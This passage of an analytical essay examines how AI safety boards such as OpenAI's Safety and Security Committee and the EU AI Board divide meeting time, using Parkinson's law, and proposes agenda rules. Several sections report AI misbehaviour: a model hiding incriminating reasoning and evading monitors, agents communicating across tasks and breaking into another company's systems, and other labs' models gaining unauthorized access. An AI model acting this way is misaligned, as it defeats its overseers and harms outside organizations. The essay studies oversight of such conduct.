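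Parkinson's committee asks for more information only about the coffee. If Kolter's account is right, the SSC has done something closer to the opposite by delaying the large item until it had more evidence. This also weakens the case for crowding out, which requires limited meeting time. A committee that can postpone a release doesn't have to settle a hard evaluation question in the time left after a debate about wording.

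Kolter's testimony is limited as evidence, partly because he was describing his own committee's performance. Two formal requests could be many or few, depending on how many models the committee reviewed. The committee might have requested data to challenge the company's main conclusion or to get a missing appendix. The lack of pushback is also ambiguous, like the low rate of disagreement with chief executives on the Israeli corporate boards. OpenAI may accept the SSC's authority, or the SSC may have asked only for delays that OpenAI was willing to accept.

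The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 raised the kind of question a board needs specialists to answer. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. But OpenAI found Astra less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

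The drop in flags could therefore partly reflect poorer detection. OpenAI responds that the evasion results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often across its alignment tests overall. This is a serious response, but judging it requires knowing how the flags work and what they would miss. Under the Delaware terms, the SSC could have held back Astra over this question even if the model had met every condition in the company's framework. OpenAI's safety overview for the release does not mention the committee.

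News of a delay doesn't reveal much about a committee either. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed Astra to add safeguards and submitted it to the US government for review before release. Later that month, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported that the company had pulled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1. Executives, the government or the SSC could cause delays like these. To credit the SSC, an outsider would need to know what it asked for and what the company had already planned to do.

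### The group that looks first

The Safety Advisory Group examines a model internally before the SSC's final review. It judges capability thresholds and safeguards, works out how the model might cause serious harm, and can call in independent experts. The group does roughly what the sub-committee did for Parkinson's members, so a short discussion by the directors may be enough if the group has done its work well.

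How long the SSC discusses a test depends heavily on what the earlier review passes on. Suppose seven people review a test of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks. Four conclude that the model is below the threshold, while three think the testers didn't try hard enough to bring out its abilities. A report with both views gives the SSC a question to pursue. If the report contains only the majority's conclusion, the directors may approve it quickly because they see nothing to dispute. The discussion would then be as short as Parkinson's law predicts, even though the directors had not avoided anything.

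The Safety Advisory Group resembles G42's governance board of four company officers more than it resembles the SSC. Officers can follow a model's development daily and send their own staff to check a result, but they also answer to executives who may want to release the model. The SSC's directors are further from both the evidence and the executives. OpenAI tried to combine the two arrangements in 2024 by putting employees on the committee with the directors. The later SSC is more independent, but the head of preparedness is no longer a member.

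### Other ways to miss a question

If a serious problem emerges after a company releases a model, the board may have spent its meeting on trivia, but at least three other explanations are possible. The board's minutes could help to distinguish between them.

| Explanation | What the minutes would show |
|---|---|
| Law of triviality | The hard question gets a few minutes and a minor, easier item gets far longer |
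| The question never reached the board | No mention of it before the decision, although employees had already discussed it |
| The members lacked staff | Members ask about it repeatedly, and only the company's own employees supply answers |
| Commercial pressure decided it | Members discuss the risk properly, then approve the release on the planned date with weak conditions |

### When nobody tells the board

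A disputed example from the trial predates the SSC. Steven Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, claimed that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reported that Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, to assume that this was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

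Microsoft's lawyer tried to discredit Schizer by saying he knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer said he didn't need to know the technology to judge a board's responsibilities, and he seems right about that. Anybody can understand the question "Did the model have its safety review?" If a board didn't ask it, the reason probably wasn't that the subject was too hard to understand, and the directors may not have known there was anything to ask.

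Natasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2018 to 2023, testified that the nonprofit structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. She said the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman told it. Altman testified that he believed he was honest and trustworthy. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal. The verdict does not by itself establish what happened with GPT-4 Turbo. McCauley's point about relying on company leaders for information applies to any board that cannot inspect the company for itself.

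The Hugging Face incident raises the same problem for the SSC. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July 2026, but there were earlier warning signs. In May, a team at OpenAI noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were communicating, but the team did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, employees linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. The company fixed the server and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.

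This account comes from Not For Private Gain, which says it does not know whether the SSC played any part in these events or had heard about earlier failures to isolate models. OpenAI has said that the SSC is overseeing its investigation of the incident, but that does not show what the committee knew in June.

The timing alone could have kept the matter off an agenda. The advice not to stop and the decision to resume both came within the ten days from 27 June to 7 July. If a committee meets once every 30 days, there is about a one in three chance that a regular meeting falls in a given ten-day period. The SSC may meet more often or hold emergency meetings, but someone would still have to tell it of an emergency, and employees who thought the evaluation could safely continue had little reason to report one.

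A researcher would need to compare the minutes with the company's internal incident records. If employees discussed the agents' communication in May but it first appears in the SSC's minutes in late July, the committee probably hadn't been told about it earlier. If it appears in the June minutes between two long discussions of policy wording, Parkinson's law becomes a much better explanation. Someone could also have briefed a member informally without the briefing being recorded in the minutes, so the researcher would need to check messages to members too.

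The SSC's structure cannot fully explain incidents of this kind, because they have also happened at companies with different boards. Models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems after the companies tested them in environments that were not properly isolated. Not For Private Gain describes OpenAI's case as arguably the most serious.

The SSC's approval right covers the corporation's actions on "safety and security", but OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets those words. Resuming a paused evaluation might count, or the company might treat it as an ordinary engineering decision. If it did the latter, the committee might not get to approve the decision that mattered, even if it had strong powers over releases.

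### Directors without a staff

Not For Private Gain argues that part-time directors need their own staff. The 2025 agreements require the corporation to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs. By September 2026, the nonprofit had hired people to make grants, but the group had found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

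Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if Kolter's committee could hire staff. He approved of Kolter as chair. Less than a year later, he and four others signed the Not For Private Gain report.

Directors who already know the right questions to ask might gain more from staff than from a longer meeting. Suppose five directors each give the committee eight hours a month. Together they have 40 hours, or one person's working week, for both reading and meetings. One full-time analyst would add about 160 hours a month. The analyst could rerun a calculation, ask the testers which attacks they left out, or read the logs behind a summary.

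The evidence that the SSC lacks such help is incomplete. The agreement about support for the nonprofit is not public, and directors may be using the corporation's employees or outside advisers without announcing it. When OpenAI formed the committee, it said it would retain outside experts, including two former cybersecurity and national security officials. The OpenAI Foundation defends its governance by saying it has added people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions, and Christiano's appointment supports that claim. He also becomes the second director, after Kolter, to sit on the nonprofit's board without a vote on the corporation's. But he still works for the US government, so he adds expertise without making the SSC a full-time body.

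A board with too few staff could look diligent in its meeting minutes. Its members might question a test result for an hour, hear that the company will report back, and ask nearly the same question at the next meeting. It would help to know who wrote the board's papers and whether anyone outside the development team had checked them. If the members had independent analysis and ignored it, staffing would be the wrong explanation.

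### When the company wants to release

Commercial pressure can also decide a question that everyone understands. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the company shifted its focus from research towards products during her years there. At the end of 2024 she learned that it would disband her team, which studied the risks of highly capable AI. Not For Private Gain also points to the two directors who joined in 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince. Both run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. This is a potential conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence that either has voted for a release to help his business.

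OpenAI's answer rests partly on legal agreements, which require the corporation's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide a safety or security issue. The company can also point to its response to the Hugging Face incident. It paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of the training for Astra, and held back certain larger runs until 28 August, when it had set stricter requirements for them. Pausing this work in a competitive industry is expensive, so the pause is some evidence that OpenAI will put safety ahead of profit. It is weaker evidence about ordinary releases, because a company whose models have just broken into another company also has commercial reasons to be careful.

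Altman argues more broadly that becoming a for-profit business was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. Campbell agreed in cross-examination that commercial AI products require a great deal of computing power, but said that the mission did not necessarily need it. Records of the SSC's meetings could not resolve their disagreement about what the mission requires.

Christiano's reasons for joining the OpenAI board suggest that competition may limit even a well-informed committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimates the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three, and stresses that these numbers are subjective. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make the risk acceptable. He thinks developers can slow down on their own, but that reducing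 the risk enough would take coordination within and between countries. A committee could therefore understand a danger, discuss it at length and still conclude that stopping one company would achieve too little.

Minutes are least useful for detecting commercial pressure, because directors who are not allowed to consider shareholders' interests are unlikely to record that they did. A researcher could look instead at whether the company set the launch date before the review began, and whether the conditions in a draft decision became weaker in the final version. It would also be suspicious if the board approved models faster whenever a competitor was about to release one, unless the models it approved at those times were easier to assess.

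These causes can overlap. A manager facing a launch date might decide that a worrying result does not need to go to the SSC, and the committee might then spend the spare time on the wording of a policy. Its minutes would record a long discussion of an easy subject and omit the result. Anyone who read only the minutes would probably blame the committee for the manager's decision.

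## Government evaluation bodies and how the law could be tested on them

OpenAI keeps the agendas and minutes of its Safety and Security Committee confidential, so outsiders cannot check how the committee divides its meeting time. Some government committees, including the European Union's AI Board, publish theirs. The AI Board's minutes show what members discussed, but not for how long.

### Testers and committees

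The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, have technical staff who test AI models and report the results. For Anthropic's Mythos model, the British institute took six days to publish extensive tests of cyber capabilities, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. The law of triviality is about committees going through an agenda, so it does not apply to this work. It could apply to the meetings where an institute's managers decide what to test next, but those are internal.

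Other public bodies do meet to an agenda. In the United States, Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee to advise the president. Federal law requires advisory committees to hold most of their meetings in public and to keep detailed minutes. A researcher could use any surviving recordings of the committee's sessions to time the discussion of each agenda item.

Under the AI Act, its main law on AI, the EU has an AI Board of national officials and a scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 65* gives the Act's rules for the Board, and its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) gives the detailed rules for the panel. The Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

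| | AI Board | Scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | One representative per member state | 60 experts, independent of AI developers |
| Task | Advise on applying the AI Act consistently | Warn of systemic risks and advise on evaluation methods |
| Who sets the work | The Commission's AI Office prepares the agenda | The Commission assigns tasks, but members can start their own |
| Meetings | Ten from September 2024 to November 2026 | Two regular meetings and a special one by late November 2026 |
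| What it must publish | Agendas, participants and minutes, with confidential parts removed | Members' names and interests, rules of procedure, opinions, and conclusions of hearings |

The European Artificial Intelligence Board (2024) adopted rules at its first meeting under which the AI Office drafts the agenda in consultation with the chair. Any member can suggest an item, and the Office "should" add one if at least three states give reasons for it. Members can still change the agenda when the meeting opens. Aubard (2026) reports in *AI Act* that the Board approved new rules on 18 November 2026, under which it will elect its chair for two years. The new rules may also have changed the details of agenda-setting, but the AI Act itself gives the job to the AI Office.

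### What the AI Board talks about

The European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025) contains the minutes of the third meeting, held in Brussels on 24 March 2025. Between the opening and the closing remarks, the Board took six items:

- national arrangements for enforcing the AI Act
- the Commission's plans for AI policy
- guidelines and other texts that the AI Office was preparing
- a technical briefing by the Office's safety team on recent developments in AI
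- communications and help with compliance
- the Board's own sub-groups and observers

Parts of the meeting resemble the one in Parkinson's chapter. The members set up a sub-group to review their own rules of procedure. They discussed whether the secretariats of two European Parliament committees could attend as observers, and postponed the decision for further analysis, as Parkinson's committee did with the coffee. Before closing, they discussed how detailed the minutes should be. But whether Parliament's staff can observe a regulatory body matters more than coffee, and the Board may have dealt with all three items quickly.

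The Commission also published short summaries of other meetings, including *Second meeting of the AI Board* (2024) and *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026). The topics of these three meetings are grouped by subject below.

| Meeting | Texts, procedure and communications | Policy and national practice | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, December 2024 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Third, March 2025 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
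| Seventh, March 2026 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| All 17 topics | 9 (53%) | 7 (41%) | 1 (6%) |

None of the 17 topics was clearly about test results. The safety team's briefing in March 2025 came closest. It may have included test results, but the minutes do not record what the team presented.

These figures cover three of the ten meetings, and the summaries of two of those three give only highlights. The topics could also be sorted or counted differently. Classing the discussion of national enforcement as procedure would put ten topics in the first column instead of nine. Counting the four decisions in the item on sub-groups and observers separately would raise that column's share from 53% to 60%. Technology may also have taken up more of the later meetings. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) mentions a discussion of the latest technological developments.

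Even an exact count would not show that the Board neglects evaluations. Its job is to help 27 countries apply one law consistently, so it ought to discuss guidelines, and a guideline that defines which practices are illegal is hardly trivial. Test results can still reach the Board through the AI Office, which must inform the Board before acting on a formal warning from the scientific panel about a model.

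### The panel with the harder questions

The scientific panel is closer to an AI safety review board, because it advises on the risks of particular models and how to evaluate them. According to the European Commission, it held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel. Its members include Yoshua Bengio and other researchers who have spent years on AI risk, so few of them are likely to share the ignorance of Parkinson's committee.

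Panel members may still depend on a handful of colleagues. For each task, the Commission can appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. If the rapporteur wants documents from a developer, at least a third of the panel must agree, and the AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. Only the rapporteur and contributors see what the developer sends. Issuing a formal warning takes a majority of the whole panel, which is 31 votes out of 60, so at least 28 would come from members who had not read the documents.

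This resembles the hidden-profile experiments. If each of the three readers mentioned a given fact with probability 0.3, the panel would hear it 66% of the time. A rapporteur should do much better, since reporting is the job, but the other members would have trouble noticing what the report left out.

The panel is thus a better place than the AI Board to look for hard evaluation questions, but its minutes are harder to get because the regulation does not require its secretariat to publish agendas or minutes. A researcher would need permission to attend meetings or would have to persuade the secretariat to keep a log.

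### How to time a committee

The AI Board's minutes record that the meeting ran from 10:00 to 16:45, but not how long each item took. If breaks took 45 minutes, the eight items, including the opening and closing, averaged 45 minutes each, though the safety team's briefing could have taken ten minutes or two hours.

The length of the written record doesn't reliably show how long a committee spent on each item. The minutes contain about 270 words on sub-groups and observers and about 55 on the technical briefing, but four decisions need four entries, whereas a clerk can record an hour's confidential briefing in a sentence. Counting items can also mislead. If a committee spends five minutes on each of nine policy edits and two hours on one set of test results, the edits make up 90% of the items but 27% of the time. The recordings of research ethics boards left the same problem.

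In a proper test, two coders would read the agenda and papers before the meeting and separately rate each item from 1 to 5, first for its stakes and then for how easy it is to grasp. If they heard the discussion first, a long argument could make a subject seem important. For the first rating, they would write down what would change if the committee decided differently. For the second, they could also survey members anonymously about which items they felt able to discuss, because an item that is hard for the AI Board could be easy for the scientific panel.

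The ratings are useful only if the coders mostly agree. Suppose two coders each label half of 40 items as high-stakes, and they give 32 items the same label. That is 80% agreement, but they would have agreed on about 50% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement, is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, so the coders still disagree a good deal about what matters. If they did much worse, the researchers would have to write clearer definitions before timing anything.

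The researchers would then time each agenda item from recordings. If members don't allow recording, a clerk could note when each item starts and stops without writing down what anyone says. Recordings are better because they also show what people discussed within an item. For example, the discussion under "test results" might be mostly about the wording of the press release.

### What each result would mean

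Comparing items from the same meeting avoids a weakness of Jordan's study of a local authority. One way to do this is to fit the equation

log t = m + aS + bG + cP + dL + eW.

Here t is the number of minutes spent on an item, and m is a separate constant for each meeting, since some meetings are more leisurely than others. S is the item's stakes and G its graspability. The other terms control for the item's position on the agenda (P), the length of its papers (L) and the hours staff have already spent on it (W). If b is 0.3, for example, each extra point of graspability makes the discussion about 35% longer, other things being equal.

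The stakes reading of the law predicts that a is negative, and the graspability reading predicts that b is positive.

| Effect of higher stakes (a) | Effect of higher graspability (b) | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter discussion | None | Stakes reading |
| None, or longer discussion | Longer discussion | Graspability reading |
| Shorter discussion | Longer discussion | Both readings |
| None, or longer discussion | None, or shorter discussion | Neither reading |

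The last row would refute both readings for the committee studied, but not for every committee. The researchers would also have to set Parkinson's point of vanishing interest before the meeting by deciding which items are too small to count.

The agenda has to contain enough items that are important but easy to discuss, such as a promise of outside testing, and enough that are minor but hard to understand. If every important item were hard and every minor one easy, no analysis could separate a from b.

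Researchers would also need many items. Suppose discussion times typically vary by a factor of about two and a half for reasons unrelated to the law. By the usual formula for comparing two averages, a study would then need about 77 easy items and 77 hard ones to have an 80% chance of detecting that easy items take 50% longer. The AI Board took six items of substance at its third meeting and now meets about four times a year, so at that rate collecting 154 items would take more than six years. If easy items took twice as long as hard ones, about 53 items in total would be enough, which would take a little over two years. Finding no effect after three or four meetings would be very weak evidence that the law doesn't apply. Researchers could finish sooner by combining several committees, as long as they compared items only within each meeting.

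Staff may write long papers because an item is hard to understand. If so, adjusting for length would hide part of the effect under study. The researchers should therefore publish the results with and without the adjustments for papers and staff work. If b is positive only without them, preparation may explain why hard items get less time.

### When a short discussion is long enough

The AI Board does much of its work outside its main meetings. In March 2025, its members adopted the terms of reference for several sub-groups by consensus, after the sub-groups had discussed the drafts. They also scheduled two online technical briefings for the following month, one on a draft code of practice for general-purpose AI models and the other on guidelines about prohibited uses. A researcher who timed only the main meeting would miss those briefings and might conclude that the members had barely examined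 the texts. The Board can also adopt documents by written vote, which the timings would not include.

Independent specialists could distinguish good preparation from neglect by reading the papers before the meeting and listing the questions that a competent committee ought to settle. Suppose they list eight questions about a set of test results, and the committee spends three minutes on the item. If the papers answer six and the members ask the other two, three minutes was enough. If the papers answer two and the members ask only one in the same three minutes, five questions remain open, and the committee has repeated the failure of Parkinson's committee over the reactor.

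The same list would help show whether easy items crowd out hard ones, which timings alone cannot establish. The researchers could check whether members leave more questions on hard items unasked at meetings where an easy item has overrun. If the number stays the same however long the easy items take, the members have some other reason for not asking, and a shorter debate about wording would not help.

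## Agenda rules and what they can change

Boards can change how they run their meetings without waiting for such a study. An agenda rule can shorten a debate about wording or require a specialist to report on the evidence, but these measures address different problems.

### Taking easy items off the table

A consent agenda groups routine items into one package, which the board passes in a single vote without discussion. BoardSource's *Board Meetings*, a page of advice for nonprofit boards, explains that any member can ask ahead of time to have an item removed. The package typically includes the previous minutes, standard contracts and minor changes to procedures. BoardSource advises against including financial statements.

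Agreeing not to discuss minor items is the most direct answer to the bicycle shed problem, because members then cannot spend 45 minutes on them. Practitioners recommend it, but their advice is not backed by measurements of how much time boards save or how they use it. Jordan's local authority committee spent longer on each item when its agenda was short, so other items would probably absorb the saved time, though not necessarily the hard ones.

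Members must notice an item before they can use their right to remove it. Suppose the package contains 40 edits to a safety framework, and one changes "many" to "most" in a capability threshold. If each of five members independently has a one in ten chance of reading that edit carefully, there is a 59% chance that nobody does (0.9⁵). If the board assigns one member to read every edit, that member catches nine out of ten problems, and the other four read as before, the chance of missing this one falls to about 7%. The board could also bar from the package any edit that changes who must act, when, or at what threshold, much as BoardSource excludes the accounts.

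IRBs have a related procedure called expedited review. Under the Common Rule, the chair or an experienced member can approve certain low-risk studies alone, along with minor changes to research the board has already approved. The board must have a way to keep its other members informed. Only the full board can reject a study, which protects researchers from a single hostile reviewer. An AI board would instead want to limit what a lone reviewer can approve. That reviewer could correct a misprint or send a change to the full board, but could not approve a weaker safeguard.

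Staff can also handle wording after a committee has settled the substance. The US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Under its *Bylaws* (2021), staff checked each approved report for accuracy, grammar and clarity without altering its intent, and the report's author and the chair accepted or rejected the changes. A member who spotted a serious error could still propose deferring the report to the next meeting. The committee wrote its reports in public session, so members still discussed some wording together, but the full committee did not have to copy-edit the reports.

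All these procedures depend on somebody deciding correctly that an item is minor. That person has a good deal of power, especially if they work for the company under review.

### Order and time

Kilmister and Nahkies (2005), in *For Better Board Meetings 'Turn Your Agenda Upside Down'!*, describe a "five o'clock rush", in which a board spends most of its meeting on routine matters and hurries the important ones as members start to leave. They recommend taking the most demanding items while everyone is alert, and argue that the board loses relatively little if it never reaches the routine ones. They report that boards using a similar order are more satisfied and productive, but give no figures.

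Putting the hard item first protects it from an earlier debate that overruns, but it doesn't make members speak, as Parkinson's committee showed with the reactor. In 2021, the reactor safeguards committee scheduled items early in the meeting if they needed a report, so that the responsible member had time to draft or revise it.

A board would also have to adapt Kilmister and Nahkies's sequence carefully. They put strategy and risk first, then proposals for decision, then performance reports, which members should have read beforehand. An AI company might easily file its test results under performance reports, in which case the board would approve a release before discussing the evidence.

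Setting a time limit for each item addresses a different problem, the tendency to deliberate too long when two options are nearly equal. Krajbich and colleagues found that people choosing alone did better with a time limit, but they did not test committees. Equal limits would be a mistake, because six items in a two-hour meeting would get 20 minutes each, which is longer than needed to approve the previous meeting's minutes and probably too short for a disputed test of biological weapons knowledge.

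A better version caps the time for easy items and reserves a block for the hard one. The reserved time may still be wasted if only one member understands the test, because the others may spend an hour discussing how the slides present it. The chair also needs to be able to extend an item that turns out to matter. The board should decide at that moment which other item to shorten, because otherwise every extension will take time from the last item.

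### Questions that require an answer

Members find it harder to stay silent when each has to vote on a written question. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts such questions to its advisory committees, panels of outside experts who assess drugs and other products. FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) recommends avoiding leading questions, sending members the questions beforehand where possible, discussing them fully before any vote and then having everyone vote at once. Afterwards, the chair or an official reads out each member's name and vote, and members can explain their reasons.

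Simultaneous voting prevents members from copying those who vote before them. Discussion has to come before the vote because knowing others' opinions can also lead members to neglect evidence. In *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions* (2010), Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that people who learned the others' preferences at the start paid less attention to the facts that followed and were less likely to solve a hidden profile. This supports asking for facts before opinions, but it does not establish that voting improves the decisions of real panels. In the survey in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, 87% of 30 committee members rated voting as very important, but this does not establish that voting improves decisions either, because members may value a vote that has no effect on the quality of their advice.

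A checklist is another simple tool. Lidz suggested in *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions* that the chair could keep a list of the matters a board must address and make sure it decides each one before moving on. This would suit boards like those his team recorded, which often didn't discuss risks and benefits at all. It might also catch discussions that end without a resolution, as happened in two of the 65 cases where boards discussed how to minimize risk. But a chair could still tick off an item after a poor discussion.

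Written questions also give power to whoever writes them. In November 2020, the FDA asked a panel about aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had run two large trials of the same design, and an independent monitoring board had stopped both early because they seemed unlikely to succeed. Later analysis of one, Study 302, looked favourable, while the other, Study 301, was negative. The FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020) asked members to judge the favourable trial "independently and without regard for Study 301". *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* (Oakes, 2020) reported the votes.

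| Question, in short | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Study 302, taken alone, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does Study 103, a small early trial, support this? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Is it reasonable to treat Study 302 as the primary evidence? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The panel resisted the framing of the first question. Michael Gold, a non-voting industry representative, objected to separating two trials with identical designs. Scott Emerson, a biostatistician, called the presentation one-sided and complained that the FDA's own statistician, who doubted the evidence, had not had a chance to present his analysis. These members knew enough to see what the question left out, while the committee Parkinson described might have answered it as written.

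The FDA approved the drug anyway the following June through accelerated approval, which is allowed when a drug has an effect on a biological marker that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Dunn (2021), in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*, told the panel's chair that the FDA had judged that the drug's reduction of amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain, met that standard. He acknowledged that the panel had "not directly discussed" this route. Its members had voted on whether the drug affected the biology of the disease, but not on what became the deciding question, whether that effect was likely to help patients.

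The same could happen to an AI board. Managers might ask whether a model is safe enough for general release, get a firm no, and then offer it to a large group of "trusted partners" under a clause the board never discussed. The board could guard against this by requiring managers to bring it a new question before acting on grounds other than those it voted on.

Voting rules also do not control who votes. Before an FDA panel met in July 2026 to consider several unapproved peptides, Perrone (2026) reported in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* that its members would include people who promote them. The panel narrowly recommended broader use of four of the peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence of benefit and safety, according to Fidler (2026) in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*. The narrow margin does not prove that the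 promoters decided the result, but in a close vote the choice of members can matter more than the wording of the question.

### Someone who has to report the evidence

Many IRBs assign each application to a lead reviewer, who studies it closely and presents it to the board. On an AI board, the same rule could reduce shared-information bias. Suppose the specialist in the earlier example is the lead reviewer, and having to present raises the specialist's chance of mentioning each fact from 0.3 to 0.9. The board would then hear, on average, nine of the ten facts about the test results instead of three.

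Telling a group to be thorough does not work as well. In *Information Sampling in Structured and Unstructured Discussions* (1989), Stasser, Taylor and Hanna asked some groups to review all the relevant facts before anyone stated a preference. Across the experiment, groups mentioned 46% of the facts that every member had read but only 18% of those that a single member had read. The instruction led to more discussion, mostly of facts that everyone knew.

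Naming the expert seems to help more. In *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion* (1995), Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum gave groups of students a murder mystery, with each member getting extra clues about a different suspect. Telling members privately about their special knowledge made little difference. When the experimenters told the whole group who knew most about each suspect, the groups discussed more of the clues that only one member held. A board should therefore announce its lead reviewer rather than just send somebody the file. However, the students only had to find and repeat clues, while a reviewer of an AI evaluation also has to judge what the tests failed to measure.

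A lead reviewer can make the other members lazy, which may be why most of them said little in the IRB meetings that Candilis and colleagues examined. If the reviewer has misread the results, a quiet board will probably repeat the mistake.

Appointing two reviewers who disagree might help. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate at the start hardly ever found the best one. Groups that started out disagreeing did better, even when nobody preferred the right candidate at first. Stasser and Titus had found no such benefit in 1985, so the effect may depend on the task. The disagreements in the 2006 study were also real, and a reviewer the chair has told to disagree may be less persuasive.

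When one reviewer is not enough, a board can form an expert subcommittee. In January 2025, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had six core technical subcommittees, plus others for reactor design reviews, research and planning (*ACRS Subcommittee Structure*, 2025). A subcommittee can spend a day on a subject that the full committee could discuss for an hour. It does the competent work that, under the crowding-out formula, makes a short discussion by the full committee harmless.

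Several provisions of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Bylaws* (2026) reduce the risk that a subcommittee's summary leaves out its doubts. A subcommittee can only prepare material and recommend a course of action, no member can act as a subcommittee alone, and the full committee must deliberate before issuing any advice. A member who disagrees with a final report can attach written comments, which colleagues may endorse. Members cannot take part in reviewing their own outside work. Those with a conflict of interest may still explain facts but may not try to influence the committee's position. An AI board could apply the same rule to the person who designed a test, who is often best placed to explain it but badly placed to judge whether it was good enough.

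The bylaws also require that adequate documents be provided in good time before a review. An urgent item can skip this rule only if the committee's chair agrees after consulting the chair of the relevant subcommittee. The rule may be the most useful provision for a company approaching a launch date, because it makes a late evaluation report a reason to postpone the discussion rather than shorten it.

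### Who makes the proposal

Even a well-prepared board can get a poor result if it has only one option to vote on. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled a public agency that wants to spend as much as possible and puts a single budget to the voters. If the voters reject it, they get a fallback set in advance by law, such as no spending at all. Voters accept any budget they like at least as much as the fallback, so the worse the fallback is, the more the agency can obtain.

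Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with three voters and a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the voters will approve for the new one. If it is bad enough, they will approve a sum that all three consider too high.

An AI company might want as little delay as possible. Suppose the five members of a board want 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 more weeks of testing before a release. Management wants none and offers the board only two options: release the model now, or miss the launch window and wait 18 weeks. Each member votes for the option closer to the delay they want. The member who wants eight weeks votes to release, because releasing now is eight weeks away from that and the long delay is ten. The members who want four and six weeks also vote to release, so the proposal passes by three votes to two, although every member wanted at least four weeks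 of testing.

If the middle member wants a delay of m weeks and the fallback is a longer delay of f weeks, the shortest delay that can pass is 2m − f weeks, or zero if that is negative. This assumes that members accept a proposal that is exactly as good as the fallback.

| Delay if the board rejects the proposal | Shortest delay management can get approved | Shortfall from the middle member's choice |
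|---|---|---|
| 18 weeks | 0 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 14 weeks | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 10 weeks | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 8 weeks | 8 weeks | None |

More discussion would not change these results, because the members already know what they want and management exploits the choice it has given them. If any member could propose an amendment, eight weeks would win a majority against every other number. The board could also change the fallback, for example by requiring a rejected release to come back in eight weeks with further test results. OpenAI's SSC has some protection of this kind, since it can require safeguards as well as halt a release.

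The model assumes that the proposer knows exactly what each voter will accept and that there is only one vote. A real board can reject a proposal and wait for a better one, and managers who expect to need its approval again next month have a reason not to push too hard. Romer and Rosenthal also see an advantage in a controlled agenda, because it always produces a decision, whereas open voting with a fallback can cycle among the options without settling on one.

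Controlling the agenda can influence a group's decision even when the group has many options. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) grew out of a large flying club's vote on which aircraft to own. Members had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and two researchers who belonged to the club had a chance to shape the agenda. The researchers concluded that controlling the agenda alone appears to be enough to control the decision in some range of circumstances, though they did not yet know how wide that range was.

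The same power lets managers use any of the rules above to hide hard questions that the rules were meant to protect. If managers assemble the consent agenda, they can put a change to a threshold among the spelling corrections. If they write the questions, they can ask only about the favourable test, and if they choose the lead reviewer, they can choose an optimist.

### The right to add an item

The simplest protection is to let any member add an agenda item without management's consent. This addresses the problem that is hardest to detect from minutes, which is that some questions never reach the board. Outside evaluators would need the same right to report a worrying result that the company leaves out of its summary.

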